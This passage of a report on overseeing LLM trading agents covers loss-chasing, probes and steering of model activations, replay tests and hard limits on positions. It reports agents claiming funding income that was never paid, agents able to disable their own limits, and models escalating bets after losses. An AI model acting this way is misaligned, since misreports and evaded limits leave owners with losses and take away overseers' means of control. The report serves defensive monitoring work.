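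The distinction matters more to the developer who has to fix the agent than to an owner who has lost money. A developer can often correct fabrication by rewording the prompt. But if an agent's false reports depend on what the reader knows, it may report accurately to a well-informed tester and still mislead a busy owner.

### What the reasoning text gives away

The reasoning a model writes before placing an order is better evidence than an explanation it gives later, and software can search it easily. Lee and colleagues searched for phrases such as "recoup" and "win back". When models could choose their stakes, five of the six used these phrases more often after losses, by 4.8 to 17.7 percentage points.

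These figures compare betting rules, not individual bets. An overseer needs to know how often a model that writes about recovering its losses then raises its stake, and how often it raises its stake without mentioning recovery. Lee and colleagues report neither number, but they have released the models' raw responses, so other researchers could calculate both.

Keyword counts also produce both false positives and false negatives. GPT-4.1-mini once argued for a $5 bet, the smallest the game allowed, because a win "would help recover losses gradually without risking too much". The search counts this as loss-chasing language. In the investment game, Claude said it needed "to gain $34 or more" after losing exactly $34. The search would miss this remark because it contains none of the phrases. The problem would be worse on a trading desk, where people routinely write about prices recovering.

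The layout of the prompt can also change how often agents mention something in their reasoning. In one version of DX Terminal Pro's prompt, the sentence giving the 2.3% trading fee was in the eighth paragraph, and 3% of the agents' reasoning mentioned the fee. When the developers moved the sentence to the first paragraph, 74% did. A developer who moved the account's losses to the top of the prompt might see a similar jump in mentions of losses, with no change in the agent's trading.

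Agents that write carefully about risk do not necessarily trade carefully either. In DXAP, the fleet that traded with leverage, 45% of the turns in which agents opened a position included a statement of how far the price would have to move to liquidate it. These positions were no smaller than those opened without such a statement, and 5.8% of them were liquidated, compared with 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues think writing the distance down is a sign of an aggressive trader. Since most liquidations came from momentum agents on the highest frequency setting, the difference may simply reflect which agents wrote these statements.

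### Reading a model's internal state

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that researchers fit to predict something from these numbers, such as the size of the next bet. If the probe predicts bet size well on games it wasn't fitted to, the activations contain information about bet size.

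But the model may not be using the information. Researchers can test this by steering the model, which means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to its activations while it runs. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0). A probe along that direction reads 3. Steering by 2 units changes the activations to (5, 4), and removing the direction leaves (0, 4). If either change alters the model's bets, the direction has some influence on them.

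Lee and colleagues fitted probes to the two open models in their study, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, after removing the variation that the balance and the round number could explain. The table gives the percentage of the remaining variation that the probes explained in games they had not been fitted to. The mystery wheel is a roulette-like game whose prompt doesn't reveal how often each zone comes up.

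| Game | Model | Loss-chasing index | Betting aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | Gemma | 5.9% | 16.7% |
| Slot machine | LLaMA | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Investment game | Gemma | 0.7% | 20.3% |
| Investment game | LLaMA | 2.1% | 26.8% |
| Mystery wheel | Gemma | 10.7% | 7.2% |
| Mystery wheel | LLaMA | 14.5% | 7.0% |

The probes were weak at predicting loss-chasing, and in the investment game, the closest of the three games to trading, they could hardly predict its size at all. They did better at the simpler task of predicting whether a model staked a larger share of its balance after a loss, explaining 24% of the variation for Gemma and 32% for LLaMA on the slot machine. But a loss shrinks the balance, so this share rises even if the stake stays the same, and the probes may partly be detecting a failure to cut the stake.

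A probe is useful only if it adds information to the betting record, which an overseer usually already has. For Gemma on the slot machine, the game log alone explained 14.0% of the variation, the probe's features alone explained 16.7%, and the two together explained 20.5%. With a more detailed log, the same features added 0.2 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers split the data for testing.

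A probe fitted to one game also failed on the others, where its predictions were worse than guessing the average. An owner therefore couldn't fit a probe to gambling games and use it on a trading agent. Fitting a probe for that agent would require many examples of it escalating, and there seem to be no public examples of any trading agent doing so.

### Changing the bets by steering

For their steering test, Lee and colleagues averaged each model's activations over rounds in which it had staked unusually much for its balance and the stage of the game, then subtracted the average for rounds with unusually small stakes. Removing the resulting direction from six consecutive layers cut Gemma's average stake from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Adding it raised stakes more than adding random directions of the same size did. In Gemma, adding the direction had a stronger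 effect after a loss than after a win.

Gemma also bet more when the researchers removed a direction that tracked its remaining balance, so its restraint apparently depended in part on that information.

Steering along the probe's direction had no effect, so Lee and colleagues conclude that one direction in a model's activations represents risk and a different one sets the stake. A result in their appendix weakens that conclusion. The probe used 200 features that a separate program had extracted from the activations. When they instead fitted a probe for the same measure to the raw activations and steered along its direction, the average stake rose from 3.4% of the balance at the lowest usable setting to 20.6% at the highest. This suggests that the feature extraction may explain why steering had no effect at first, though they didn't compare the result with random directions.

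Steering isn't ready to be used to restrain a live agent. Strong settings made some replies unreadable. In Gemma, directions built on one game moved bets in another as predicted in seven of ten cases, one short of the pass mark the researchers had set in advance. In LLaMA, the directions built on the investment game and the mystery wheel moved bets the wrong way even in their own games.

### Paper and realised losses inside a model

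People in Imas's experiment took less risk after a realised loss than after a paper loss. If models did the same, forcing an agent to close its positions every evening might reduce the risks it takes after losses. Walsh and Barkett told 25 models about an earlier gain or loss, either settled or still open, and asked each for its next bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. They collected more than 53,000 usable answers.

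The models bet more after large realised losses than after small ones, whereas the findings on people predict that they would bet less. Large paper losses raised the bet, and small ones lowered it. These results give little reason to expect that settling an agent's losses would make it more cautious. They are averages over all 25 models, though, and the losses were only described in a prompt, so a particular trading agent could behave differently.

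Walsh and Barkett then examined the activations of Gemma 3 4B. They wrote pairs of prompts that described an outcome once as open and once as settled, and used the average difference in activations between the two versions as a direction. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91% of new pairs of the same kind and in 81% of pairs about betting or investing, where chance would give 50%.

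A direction in the model's activations clearly distinguished realised losses from unrealised ones, but steering along it didn't control the model's bets. Steering towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength, and steering towards "open" raised it by 12, but the median change was zero every time.

Walsh and Barkett doubt that their steering was too weak, because even weak steering in opposite directions should have moved the bets in opposite directions. Another possible explanation is that they steered only one layer, at the last position in the text. Lee and colleagues also failed when they steered a single layer with their probe's direction, but succeeded with a different direction across six layers and every position. The same might work for realised losses, but nobody appears to have tried it.

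### Written plans before a drawdown

Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't release their activations, so an outside overseer has to work from text. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, had several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, make 52 weekly decisions about a US share index, bitcoin and ether at historical prices. Xue converted each written plan into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, then measured how varied the plans were. In 85% or 97.5% of 80 cases, depending on the conversion method, the plans were less varied in the four weeks before a failure point, usually a low in the account, than at other times.

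There are several problems with using this as an early warning. Xue's analysis marks ten failure points in GPT-5.5's 52 weeks. The four-week periods before them could cover as many as 40 weeks, and a warning that is active about three-quarters of the time isn't useful.

The measure is also doubtful. Xue calls it effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the plans differ. For GPT-5.5, the reported fall in one version of the test is 280, but 52 plans can differ from one another in at most 51 independent ways, so the calculation must have measured something else.

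Xue also tested activations by feeding the recorded plans to a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The plans again looked less varied before failures. But Qwen was reading another model's trading plans, so its activations can't show what was happening inside the model that made the trades.

An agent can lose money without escalating, so even a reliable warning of drawdowns wouldn't be a warning of escalation. Xue ran five models under three kinds of feedback about their risk, and all 15 runs lost money. In every run, the total size of the model's proposed positions was smaller late in the run than early on. A risk check kept cutting the models' orders, which may have led them to propose less, but proposals also shrank in the five runs whose prompts didn't report those cuts. This is modest evidence that recent models don't usually chase losses when they trade.

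### Checking the order before it goes out

Barton and colleagues couldn't access their trading model's activations because they used Qwen3.7-plus through an outside provider. Instead, they gave a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-4B, the same account and market information and the order the trading model had written. They used the smaller model's activations to predict whether the position would end in liquidation, then compared that prediction with one based on 25 ordinary features.

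Of 6,390 positions, 205 ended in liquidation. When each method could flag 10% of the orders, the ordinary features caught 57 of the liquidations and the smaller model's activations caught 71. Flagging orders at random would have caught about 20. The improvement over ordinary features is real but small, and Barton and colleagues call it provisional. About 570 of the roughly 640 orders flagged using the activations didn't lead to a liquidation.

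The smaller model's activations added nothing to the ordinary features unless the text it read included the order itself. The method therefore can't warn that an agent is about to do something reckless, but it could be used to hold back an order before it reaches the exchange.

A much cruder rule, flagging every order from momentum agents on the highest frequency setting, would have caught more of the liquidations (128) by flagging about 11% of all orders. The researchers found this pattern in the same data, so the rule would probably do less well on new trades. Still, an owner can read an agent's settings without access to its activations.

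To detect escalation, which is different from liquidation, the check would need to predict whether an order increases risk after a loss. An overseer can calculate that from the order and the account.

### Signals an owner can use today

An order check is practical now. In the DXAP fleet, flagging 10% of orders would have meant about 14 a day, few enough for one person to review, and one or two of those would have ended in liquidation. The check needs only the text, so the owner can run it even on a closed model's orders.

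An agent's reasoning text is worth keeping and searching for passages that warrant an investigation, as long as reassuring passages aren't enough to close one. At Société Générale, staff closed alerts when Kerviel explained them, and a language model can produce explanations faster than he could. For the same reason, an owner should check an agent's reported positions and losses against the exchange's or bank's figures, which the agent can't edit.

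Owners can use probes only if they run an open model themselves and have enough examples of their own agent's behaviour to fit them. Even then, judging by the slot machine evidence, most of the benefit would come from keeping a more detailed log.

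## How to detect escalation in an agent's trading record

A reviewer can measure escalation from the orders an agent sent and the fills, which are the trades the exchange or bank carried out. Fills show what happened to the account, while orders also show what the agent tried to do, including any purchase that a limit blocked.

The agent's own account is no substitute for the trading record. Barton and colleagues found that agents in the DXAP fleet reported income from funding payments on a simulated exchange that paid none. Software logs can also be wrong. In one of the laboratory's tests, 14.9% of the agents' tool calls failed although the system reported that they had succeeded.

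*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks exchange and broker records above anything an agent writes. None of the studies it surveys recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Measuring escalation requires less data, because it depends on what the agent ordered, not why. The reviewer needs the time, asset, direction, size and price of each order, the positions and equity just before it, and every deposit and withdrawal. European rules already require investment firms to monitor trading algorithms in real time and record what the algorithms do, so a bank should have most of this data.

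### The risk each order adds

For an account with one main position, a simple measure is

risk = size of position × volatility ÷ equity

where volatility is the asset's typical daily price move. The reviewer calculates this just before a fill and just after it, using the same price and volatility both times. The difference is the risk the order added. Drift can't affect it, because the price doesn't change between the two calculations.

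Suppose an agent has $100,000 of equity and holds $150,000 of ether, which typically moves 4% a day. The price falls 10%, and the agent buys $35,000 more.

| | Equity | Position | Typical daily gain or loss, as a share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $100,000 | $150,000 | 6.0% |
| After the fall | $85,000 | $135,000 | 6.4% |
| After the purchase | $85,000 | $170,000 | 8.0% |

The order added 1.6 percentage points and the market added the other 0.4. Because the measure includes volatility, it also rises when an agent swaps a stable asset for a volatile one at the same leverage. With several positions, the reviewer has to account for hedges and for assets that move together. A hedge should count only if the other party confirms it, since Rusnak and Kerviel both recorded fake hedges.

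Sometimes the only records are snapshots of the account. Calvet, Campbell and Sodini, in *Fight or Flight?*, had only year-end holdings for Swedish households and had to estimate the drift. If w is the share of wealth in risky assets, r is the return on those assets and c is the interest on cash, a household that doesn't trade ends the year with a risky share of

w(1 + r) ÷ [w(1 + r) + (1 − w)(1 + c)]

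If a household held 52.3% of its portfolio in risky assets and those assets fell by 32.1%, the risky share would drift to 41.7%. Any difference from that figure came from the household's own decisions. The formula also works for portfolios that include borrowed money, where w is above 1.

Snapshots work better for households than for agents that trade often. As Calvet and colleagues point out, frequent trading between snapshots makes the estimate of drift wrong, and the error looks like buying after losses.

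The reviewer should also remove trades the agent didn't choose. Naja and colleagues report that 12.3% of exits at Hygentra came from bookkeeping corrections, exchange events or the end of a run.

### Comparing losses with gains

An agent that adds risk after losses may also add risk after gains, so it is useful to compare what it does after each in markets of similar volatility. Volatility matters because DXAP agents took larger positions in volatile markets. If an agent does this and its losses also occur mostly in those markets, it will seem to be chasing losses even if it is only responding to volatility.

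A loss here means money lost by trading since the previous decision, including paper losses. A fall in the account balance isn't enough to show a loss, because the money may have been withdrawn. Peng (2026), in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, studied accounts on the crypto futures exchange Hyperliquid and found that 65% of apparent collapses were withdrawals.

Counting only closed positions is also a mistake, because an agent that keeps adding to a losing position may not close it for weeks. An order can be a response to a result only if the agent could see that result before placing the order.

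### A worked test

Suppose a reviewer has 40 losses and 40 gains. The agent added risk after 24 of the losses (60%) and 12 of the gains (30%), a difference of 30 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40) = 0.106

Dividing 0.30 by 0.106 gives a z-score of about 2.8. If the 80 cases were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 200.

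But they are not independent. If the market drops while the agent has six trades open, the record may show six losses and six responses to one event. Barton and colleagues found that ignoring this made intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. Widening the standard error by that factor lowers z to about 1.1, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in four. The 95% interval for the difference now runs from −22 to +82 points, so the record is not yet enough to tell whether the agent is escalating.

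With the same percentages, the reviewer would need about 120 losses and 120 gains to reach the usual threshold of z = 1.96. Even then, if the true difference is 30 points, the test will miss it about half the time. The next table shows how many cases are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Adds risk after losses / after gains | Needed if cases are independent | Needed with the 2.5 correction |
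|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% | About 40 losses and 40 gains | About 245 of each |
| 45% / 30% | About 160 of each | About 1,000 of each |

Hygentra's busiest agent closed 1,507 positions in six and a half months, enough to detect the larger difference but not the smaller one. Its least active agent closed 178, too few to detect either.

The factor of 2.5 comes from one fleet, so a reviewer should estimate the uncertainty from the agent's own record. One way is to draw whole trading days at random from the record, with repeats allowed, until the sample has as many days as the original. The reviewer recalculates the difference for that sample, repeats the whole process several thousand times and measures how widely the results vary. More trades on the same days do little to reduce the uncertainty. In Peng's data, 2,621 accounts collapsed, but on only 48 separate days.

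A reviewer who checks the result every morning will eventually flag a harmless agent. One of Barton and colleagues' p-values, the probability of a result at least as extreme arising by chance, went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data came in. The reviewer should fix the definition of a loss and the date of the test in advance, or use a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence but allows constant checks. Testing many agents also produces false alarms. Among 100 agents that never chase losses, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about five.

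### Deeper drawdowns and longer losing streaks

The comparison so far treats a 1% loss like a 30% loss. Loss-chasing should grow as an agent falls further behind, so the next step is to group its orders by the drawdown when each was placed and by the number of consecutive losses just before it.

Strict doubling is easy to recognise because the stake resets after a win, which distinguishes it from bets that are simply growing over time. *Understanding Gambling Behavior and Risk Attitudes Using Cryptocurrency-based Casino Blockchain Data*, a 2020 study of public betting records, shows a gambler whose stake went back to its original size after every win.

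A realistic sign of escalation is that an agent adds steadily more risk as its drawdown deepens, since a trading agent is unlikely to escalate in a perfectly regular pattern. The comparison has to stay within one agent. Agents that always take large risks also have the deepest drawdowns, so pooling different agents would make risk seem to rise with drawdown even if none of them had changed its behaviour.

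Trades made after long losing streaks are the most revealing, but they are rare. If an agent loses half its trades, only one trade in 16 will follow four or more losses in a row, or about 94 in a record of 1,500. Many of those will come from the same few bad weeks. Orders placed when the account is nearly empty or just before a deadline are worth grouping separately, because theory predicts the strongest incentive to gamble there.

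### Patterns from past cases

Some signs of escalation don't appear in the size of a trade. Cancelling a stop-loss, for example, raises the possible loss while the position stays the same.

| Pattern | Earlier example | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for money, borrows or transfers funds in soon after a loss | Barings | A bill or margin call on a known, approved position |
| Closes a losing position and opens a larger or longer one | China Aviation Oil | The contract was expiring and the new one is no bigger |
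| Moves a stop-loss further away, or cancels it, while losing | Some of AllPath's revisions moved stops further away | A rule written before the loss, or a software fault |
| Raises its profit target while behind | Models in the investment game raised targets during play | The owner changed the target |
| Trades in an account that routine reports leave out | Leeson's account 88888 | A genuine test or error account |
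| Repeatedly breaches limits or asks to relax them | UBS, JPMorgan | The owner has added money and approved larger trades |
| Cancels or corrects many trades | Kerviel | Bad data from the exchange |
| Pays or receives margin that doesn't fit its reported positions | Barings | Payments that arrive a day late |

The last three patterns also appear in FINRA's *Unauthorized Proprietary Trading* (2008), guidance from the body that oversees US brokers. The guidance adds large paper profits on unsettled trades, and profits from traders who are supposed to have no net position. Targets are the weakest item in the table because an agent may state them only in its own text, so a raised target is a reason to look at the orders.

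FINRA also describes firms that make traders take ten consecutive trading days off, with no access to the firm's systems. A trader who hides losses by renewing false entries can't keep doing so while away. An agent's owner can copy this by blocking its credentials while someone else reconciles the accounts. Firms should also limit what traders know about the checks on them. For an agent, that means keeping alert thresholds out of its prompt and memory.

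Whatever raised the alert, outside records should settle it, not an explanation of the kind Société Générale accepted.

### Replaying decisions with a different history

A live record can show that losses and added risk went together. A tester can check whether the history of losses changes the agent's order by replaying a decision, even before the agent handles any money. The tester saves everything the agent received at that decision, makes two versions that differ only in past profits and losses, and runs the agent on both.

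Both versions must have the same prices, positions and equity. Suppose a token traded at $90, rose to $110 and is now at $100. The agent holds 100 tokens and $90,000 in cash.

| | Started with | Bought 100 tokens at | Cash now | Equity now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss history | $101,000 | $110 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain history | $99,000 | $90 | $90,000 | $100,000 |

A Kelly bettor would place the same order with or without the loss history. If an agent consistently buys more with the loss history, its past results are affecting how much risk it takes. Hashimoto and colleagues varied the current price instead, so the market changed along with the loss.

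The model, the wording and order of the prompt, the owner's settings and the results of any tools must also stay the same. Ren and colleagues warn that a supplier can update a hosted model after a firm has tested it. The altered history must be consistent wherever it appears. Hygentra's agents, for instance, can look up past trades and their results, so changing only the account summary would give the model two contradictory histories.

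Memory notes are harder to handle because, if the tester writes a note about the loss, the experiment also measures the effect of the tester's words. It is better to run the replay first without notes, then with notes the agent wrote during a real losing run.

The loss history should contain results and no warnings, because a warning might hide loss-chasing. Xue kept the market data and portfolio the same but gave models true risk reports, invented ones or none. The invented reports, some of which described severe violations, could make the models too cautious.

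One run of each version isn't enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) replayed saved moments from a social game with altered wording, and included unaltered replays to account for this. Its model's answers could vary even with the randomness setting at zero.

An agent's trading decisions can vary widely when the same situation is replayed. Barton and colleagues replayed saved situations three times each and required the models to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in 90–95%. The tester should therefore compare the average risk added over many runs. At the study's reported costs, running 200 saved decisions ten times with each of two histories would cost about $80 with Qwen3.7-plus and $2,000 with Claude.

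Replay needs far fewer cases than a live record because the loss and gain versions of each decision have the same market conditions. If the agent added risk in 60% of loss histories and 30% of gain histories, about 40 saved decisions from different days would usually be enough to detect the difference.

However, a single decision can't show how behaviour builds up. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), researchers pushed a trading model's internal state towards emotions such as loss while another agent asked it to help manipulate the market. When they did this at one saved moment, the loss-state model condemned the request in 19 replies but still placed the trades. When they maintained the state through a whole episode, it repeatedly refused. A trading agent could also behave well at every saved decision and then rewrite its own rules after a bad week. Testing for that requires long simulated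 runs that start from different histories.

### False alarms

Rebalancing is the most common innocent reason to buy after a loss. The Swedish households offset about half of the price-driven changes in their risky share. If a household started with 52.3% in risky assets and those assets fell by 55.1%, its risky share would drop by 20 points, and it would then typically buy enough to regain about 7. An alarm for any purchase after a loss would flag this household, even though it ended the year with much less at risk.

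Most of these alarms go away if the reviewer also compares the risk after the order with the risk before the loss. A rebalancing investor stops at or below the pre-loss level, whereas the agent that bought ether raised its risk from 6% to 8%.

Some owners invest the same sum every month whatever the market does. Comparing purchases after losses with purchases after gains helps distinguish this from escalation, because regular purchases follow both. When a treasury agent pays wages, its cash falls and the share of its money in risky assets rises without any investment order, so the reviewer should record such payments separately.

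Loss-chasing is harder to rule out when an agent is soundly averaging down, because this can raise risk well above its earlier level. That is escalation whatever the motive, but not necessarily loss-chasing. The best evidence in the agent's favour is a plan, dated before the loss, that set the prices, the amounts and a cap, followed by orders that kept to it. Another check is to replay the decision with the same equity but no tokens. If the agent still chooses the same total position, the earlier loss is probably not the reason.

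### Escalation across several accounts

The reviewer should combine all accounts that draw on the same money before measuring added risk, and ignore transfers between them. For example, after a loss, an agent might cut its ether position from $100,000 to $80,000 while a second agent with the same owner buys $60,000 of ether. The first agent looks careful when its account is reviewed alone, but the owner's total position has risen to $140,000.

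Splitting the checks can make detection harder. FINRA warns that if different staff monitor different products, a trader can spread fictitious trades across products so that no single person reviews them all.

Finding which agent caused the increase is much harder than measuring it. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed runs by groups of agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. An owner can act on the total before knowing which agent was responsible.

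### How often alarms are right

FINRA gives no figures for how often its warning signs are right. The best public evidence comes from Peng, who followed 10,395 Hyperliquid accounts from June 2025 to April 2026. Each account could have been run by a person or a program. Peng counted an account as a blow-up if trading losses took it more than 70% below its peak and it didn't recover to 80% of that peak within 30 days.

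Peng tested four alarms on 990 blow-ups and 404 stable accounts. An alarm counted only if it went off before the account's first liquidation and before the account had fallen 30% from its peak.

| Alarm | Went off before a blow-up | Went off on a stable account |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage above the account's own usual range | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Drawdown getting faster | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Leverage rising while adding to a losing position | 15.3% | 17.1% |
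| Combined measure of leverage, use of stops and signs of revenge trading | 2.1% | 4.0% |

The third alarm is almost a definition of doubling down, but it was useless as an early warning of ruin because it went off slightly more often on accounts that survived than on accounts that were ruined.

Detecting escalation is a different task because loss-chasing begins after a loss, and Peng's rules excluded any alarm that came after a 30% fall. A separate analysis of 2,477 blow-ups compared the date when trading first became clearly riskier with the date when equity first fell 10% below its peak. Riskier trading came first in 216 accounts. It came at the same time or later in 546 (22%), which is the order loss-chasing would produce.

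That doesn't mean 22% of them chased losses, because Peng's measure of leverage is rough and there is no matching figure for stable accounts that fell 10%. Another 1,706 accounts, or 69%, showed no clear change in behaviour before they collapsed. Some of these had probably taken too much risk from the start, so even a perfect escalation detector would not have flagged them.

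## Limits and stops that prevent escalation

Most of the ruined accounts in Peng's data showed no clear change in behaviour before they collapsed, so an alarm that detects escalation would not have gone off. A limit on position size still applies to such accounts, because it holds whatever the agent's reason for wanting the position. Owners need several limits, because an agent can get round almost any single one.

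### Instructions and hard limits

An owner can write a limit into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, but a hard limit requires separate software that checks every order and rejects those that break the limit.

Barton and colleagues tried the first kind of instruction on DXAP, their leveraged fleet, requiring agents to state each position's distance to liquidation before opening it. Positions opened with such a statement were no smaller than those opened without one, and 5.8% of them ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others.

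The same laboratory's memecoin fleet had both kinds of control. The trade-size slider only changed the prompt, while software enforced a separate maximum trade size by rejecting any larger order. Barton and colleagues report that this maximum could be anything from 5% to 100%, and at 100% it restricts very little. A cap on one trade also doesn't stop an agent from placing another five minutes later.

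Published designs often have no hard limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* audited the released code of seven academic trading agents and found that none enforced a stop-loss, position cap or drawdown limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the most popular of the seven, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its code contains neither. None of the seven can send orders to a broker, so the omissions do no harm until someone connects an agent to a real account.

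Agents that trade options do somewhat better. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) scored 26 such systems from their public code and documentation. Of the 22 that can place orders, 10 enforce some limit outside the model before an order goes out. In seven more, the agent can clear or disable the limit. Only three of the eight interfaces brokers provide have a hard limit. Two of the best-protected systems had zero and three stars on GitHub, where developers star projects they like. The study would have missed any controls that brokers don't document.

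Hard limits aren't difficult to build. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a prediction-market agent whose software checks each order against caps on individual trades, total open positions, and related bets on one event. The software also closes positions that lose too much and blocks new ones once drawdown passes a threshold. It gives a reason for each refusal that a reviewer can read later.

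### A leverage cap that shrinks with drawdown

Blocking all new positions at one threshold leaves an agent free to escalate until it gets there. A cap that shrinks with each loss acts earlier. Suppose an agent starts with $10 million, may use leverage of up to 2, and has a cap that falls evenly to zero at a 10% drawdown:

leverage cap = 2 × (1 − drawdown ÷ 10%)

| Drawdown | Leverage cap | Equity | Largest total position | Further price fall that takes drawdown to 10% |
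|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | $10.0 million | $20.0 million | 5.0% |
| 2% | 1.6 | $9.8 million | $15.7 million | 5.1% |
| 4% | 1.2 | $9.6 million | $11.5 million | 5.2% |
| 6% | 0.8 | $9.4 million | $7.5 million | 5.3% |
| 8% | 0.4 | $9.2 million | $3.7 million | 5.4% |
| 10% | 0 | $9.0 million | None | |

Say the agent holds a $10 million position and the price falls by 4%. The position and the equity are now both worth $9.6 million. If the agent tries to double the position to $19.2 million, the software rejects the order because the leverage cap of 1.2 limits the position to $11.5 million. The agent could still add $1.9 million to the losing position, which would raise its leverage from 1.0 to 1.2.

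The rule can fail if losses are too large before the next adjustment, as the last column of the table shows. *On Control of Drawdown* (Hsieh, 2026) proves that a drawdown limit is certain to hold only if the worst possible loss before the next adjustment, including trading costs, is no larger than the cushion, which is the amount by which equity exceeds the lowest level allowed. At a 4% drawdown, the cushion is $600,000, and a 5.2% fall on $11.5 million would use it up.

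Prices sometimes jump further than that with no chance to trade in between. An 8% gap would cost the agent about $920,000 and take its drawdown to 13.2%. To withstand such a gap at this point, it could hold only $7.5 million. The owner must therefore decide in advance how large a single move could be, and nobody can estimate this reliably for a volatile cryptocurrency.

Hsieh cites 1993 work by Grossman and Zhou, which found that tying positions to the cushion is the best policy when an investor can adjust them continuously. Hsieh shows that when the investor adjusts them only at intervals and returns are independent, the best policy of this type earns at least as much on average as any constant leverage that obeys the same limit.

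Constant leverage does badly because an agent would have to keep it at about 0.1 from the start to be sure of losing less than 10% through 20 falls of 5% each. The shrinking cap can start at 2 because it stops the agent after the first such fall. These limits don't give the agent any skill, and they can't make a losing strategy profitable.

An agent or owner can weaken the rule without breaking it. If the agent moves $400,000 into the account at a 4% drawdown, equity returns to $10 million, and simple software would register no drawdown and restore the cap of 2. The software should instead raise the recorded peak by the same proportion as equity, to about $10.4 million, which keeps the drawdown at 4%.

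The owner may also reset the peak after the agent has stopped, which lets it lose another 10%. Two resets allow a total loss of about 27%. The agent still needs some way to restart, because an account with no positions can't recover to its old peak. Someone other than the agent should decide whether to restart it, preferably someone who didn't choose its strategy.

Stepped limits are more common than smooth ones, and they can be coded incorrectly. *Sharpe-Driven Stock Selection and Liquidiy-Constrained Portfolio Optimization* (2025) describes a trading bot that closes all its positions once drawdown passes 6%, then waits a day. Between 4% and 6%, the paper's text limits positions to 40% of capital, but its pseudo-code sets them at 60%. On $9.5 million of equity, those figures are $3.8 million and $5.7 million. The one-day wait also achieves little unless something resets the peak, because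 drawdown will still be above 6% when the wait ends.

### Leverage scaled to volatility

Leverage of 2 is riskier on a memecoin than on a government bond. A volatility limit adjusts for this by allowing half as much leverage when typical price moves are twice as large. If the cap of 2 suits an asset that moves 2% a day, an asset that moves 4% a day gets a cap of 1, which falls to 0.6 at a 4% drawdown.

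DXAP had no such limit, and its median leverage stayed at 5.0 however volatile the market was. Matching the risk of 5.0 leverage in the calmest sixth of positions would have required about 0.9 in the most volatile sixth. Results worsened with volatility even after Barton and colleagues excluded all liquidations. They recommend having the trading tool adjust leverage for volatility instead of asking the model to do it, but they haven't reported a test of that change.

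Volatility limits rely on recent price moves, so they allow the largest positions after a long quiet spell, which may be just before a crash. The fixed cap on leverage should therefore stay in place. Someone independent also needs to control the volatility estimate. JPMorgan ended a breach of its risk limit by adopting a model that produced a lower estimate of risk.

Neither kind of cap works well for options that an agent has sold. Wang and Saxena describe an agent that sells a put option, which gives the buyer the right to sell it shares at $100, and buys a put at $95 as protection, collecting a net $1 a share. The most it can lose on a contract for 100 shares is $400. Without the protection, it is making the same bet on the direction of the price but can lose $9,900. An agent that is behind might prefer the unprotected version because it brings in more cash upfront. The remedy is to calculate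 the worst possible loss on every order before sending it, which only 4 of the 22 systems do.

### Stops attached when a position opens

If the agent sets a stop-loss when it opens a position, it decides when to exit before it has a loss to recover. Software can then let the agent move the stop closer to the market price but never further away.

The best evidence for this control comes from Barton and colleagues, who compared the agents' own exits with a fixed rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. Across 6,400 positions, the fixed rule improved the result by 39 basis points per position, with a 95% interval from 21 to 57. About 60% of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. Without those positions, the rule still added about 17 basis points, though the interval runs from 2 to 31.

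The true benefit may be smaller because the simulator filled orders at exactly the quoted price, whereas a real stop in a falling market often fills at a worse one. The rule reduced losses but did not produce a profit. Even the best of the 16 exit rules tested lost about 10 basis points per position, though the uncertainty interval includes a small gain.

A stop works only if it reaches the exchange. The system left 24 of 35 new DXAP positions unprotected because it had reached a quota on protective orders and didn't try again. Barton and colleagues want the position and its stop to be submitted as a single instruction, so that the position doesn't open if the stop fails.

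Even a working stop limits only the loss on one position. After the stop closes a trade at a loss, the agent can open the same trade again, or a larger one. In the $10 million example, hitting a 2% stop on an $11.5 million position loses $230,000 and raises drawdown from 4% to 6.3%. Only the shrinking leverage cap then prevents the agent from reopening the position at the same size.

### A fixed stake for a period after a loss

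On the slot machine, LLaMA went bankrupt far more often when it could change its stake every round. This suggests having software block any increase in total risk for 24 hours after a loss of, say, 1% of equity, while still letting the agent reduce its positions.

The limit has to cover total risk, because an agent that may not place an order above $500,000 can still place ten orders of $500,000. It should also count pending orders. If an agent's positions fall from $8 million to $7.6 million, the freeze would keep them at or below $7.6 million until the next day. The freeze would also prevent the agent from raising its leverage from 1.0 to 1.2 after a loss, which the shrinking cap allowed.

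Nobody appears to have tested this on a trading agent. The slot-machine result may not carry over, because LLaMA often stopped playing when it couldn't change its stake, whereas a trading agent may wait for the freeze to end. The freeze also blocks sensible purchases, including rebalancing. Delaying those by a day usually costs little, but an agent that only buys sudden dips would miss most of its opportunities.

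### New money needs someone else's approval

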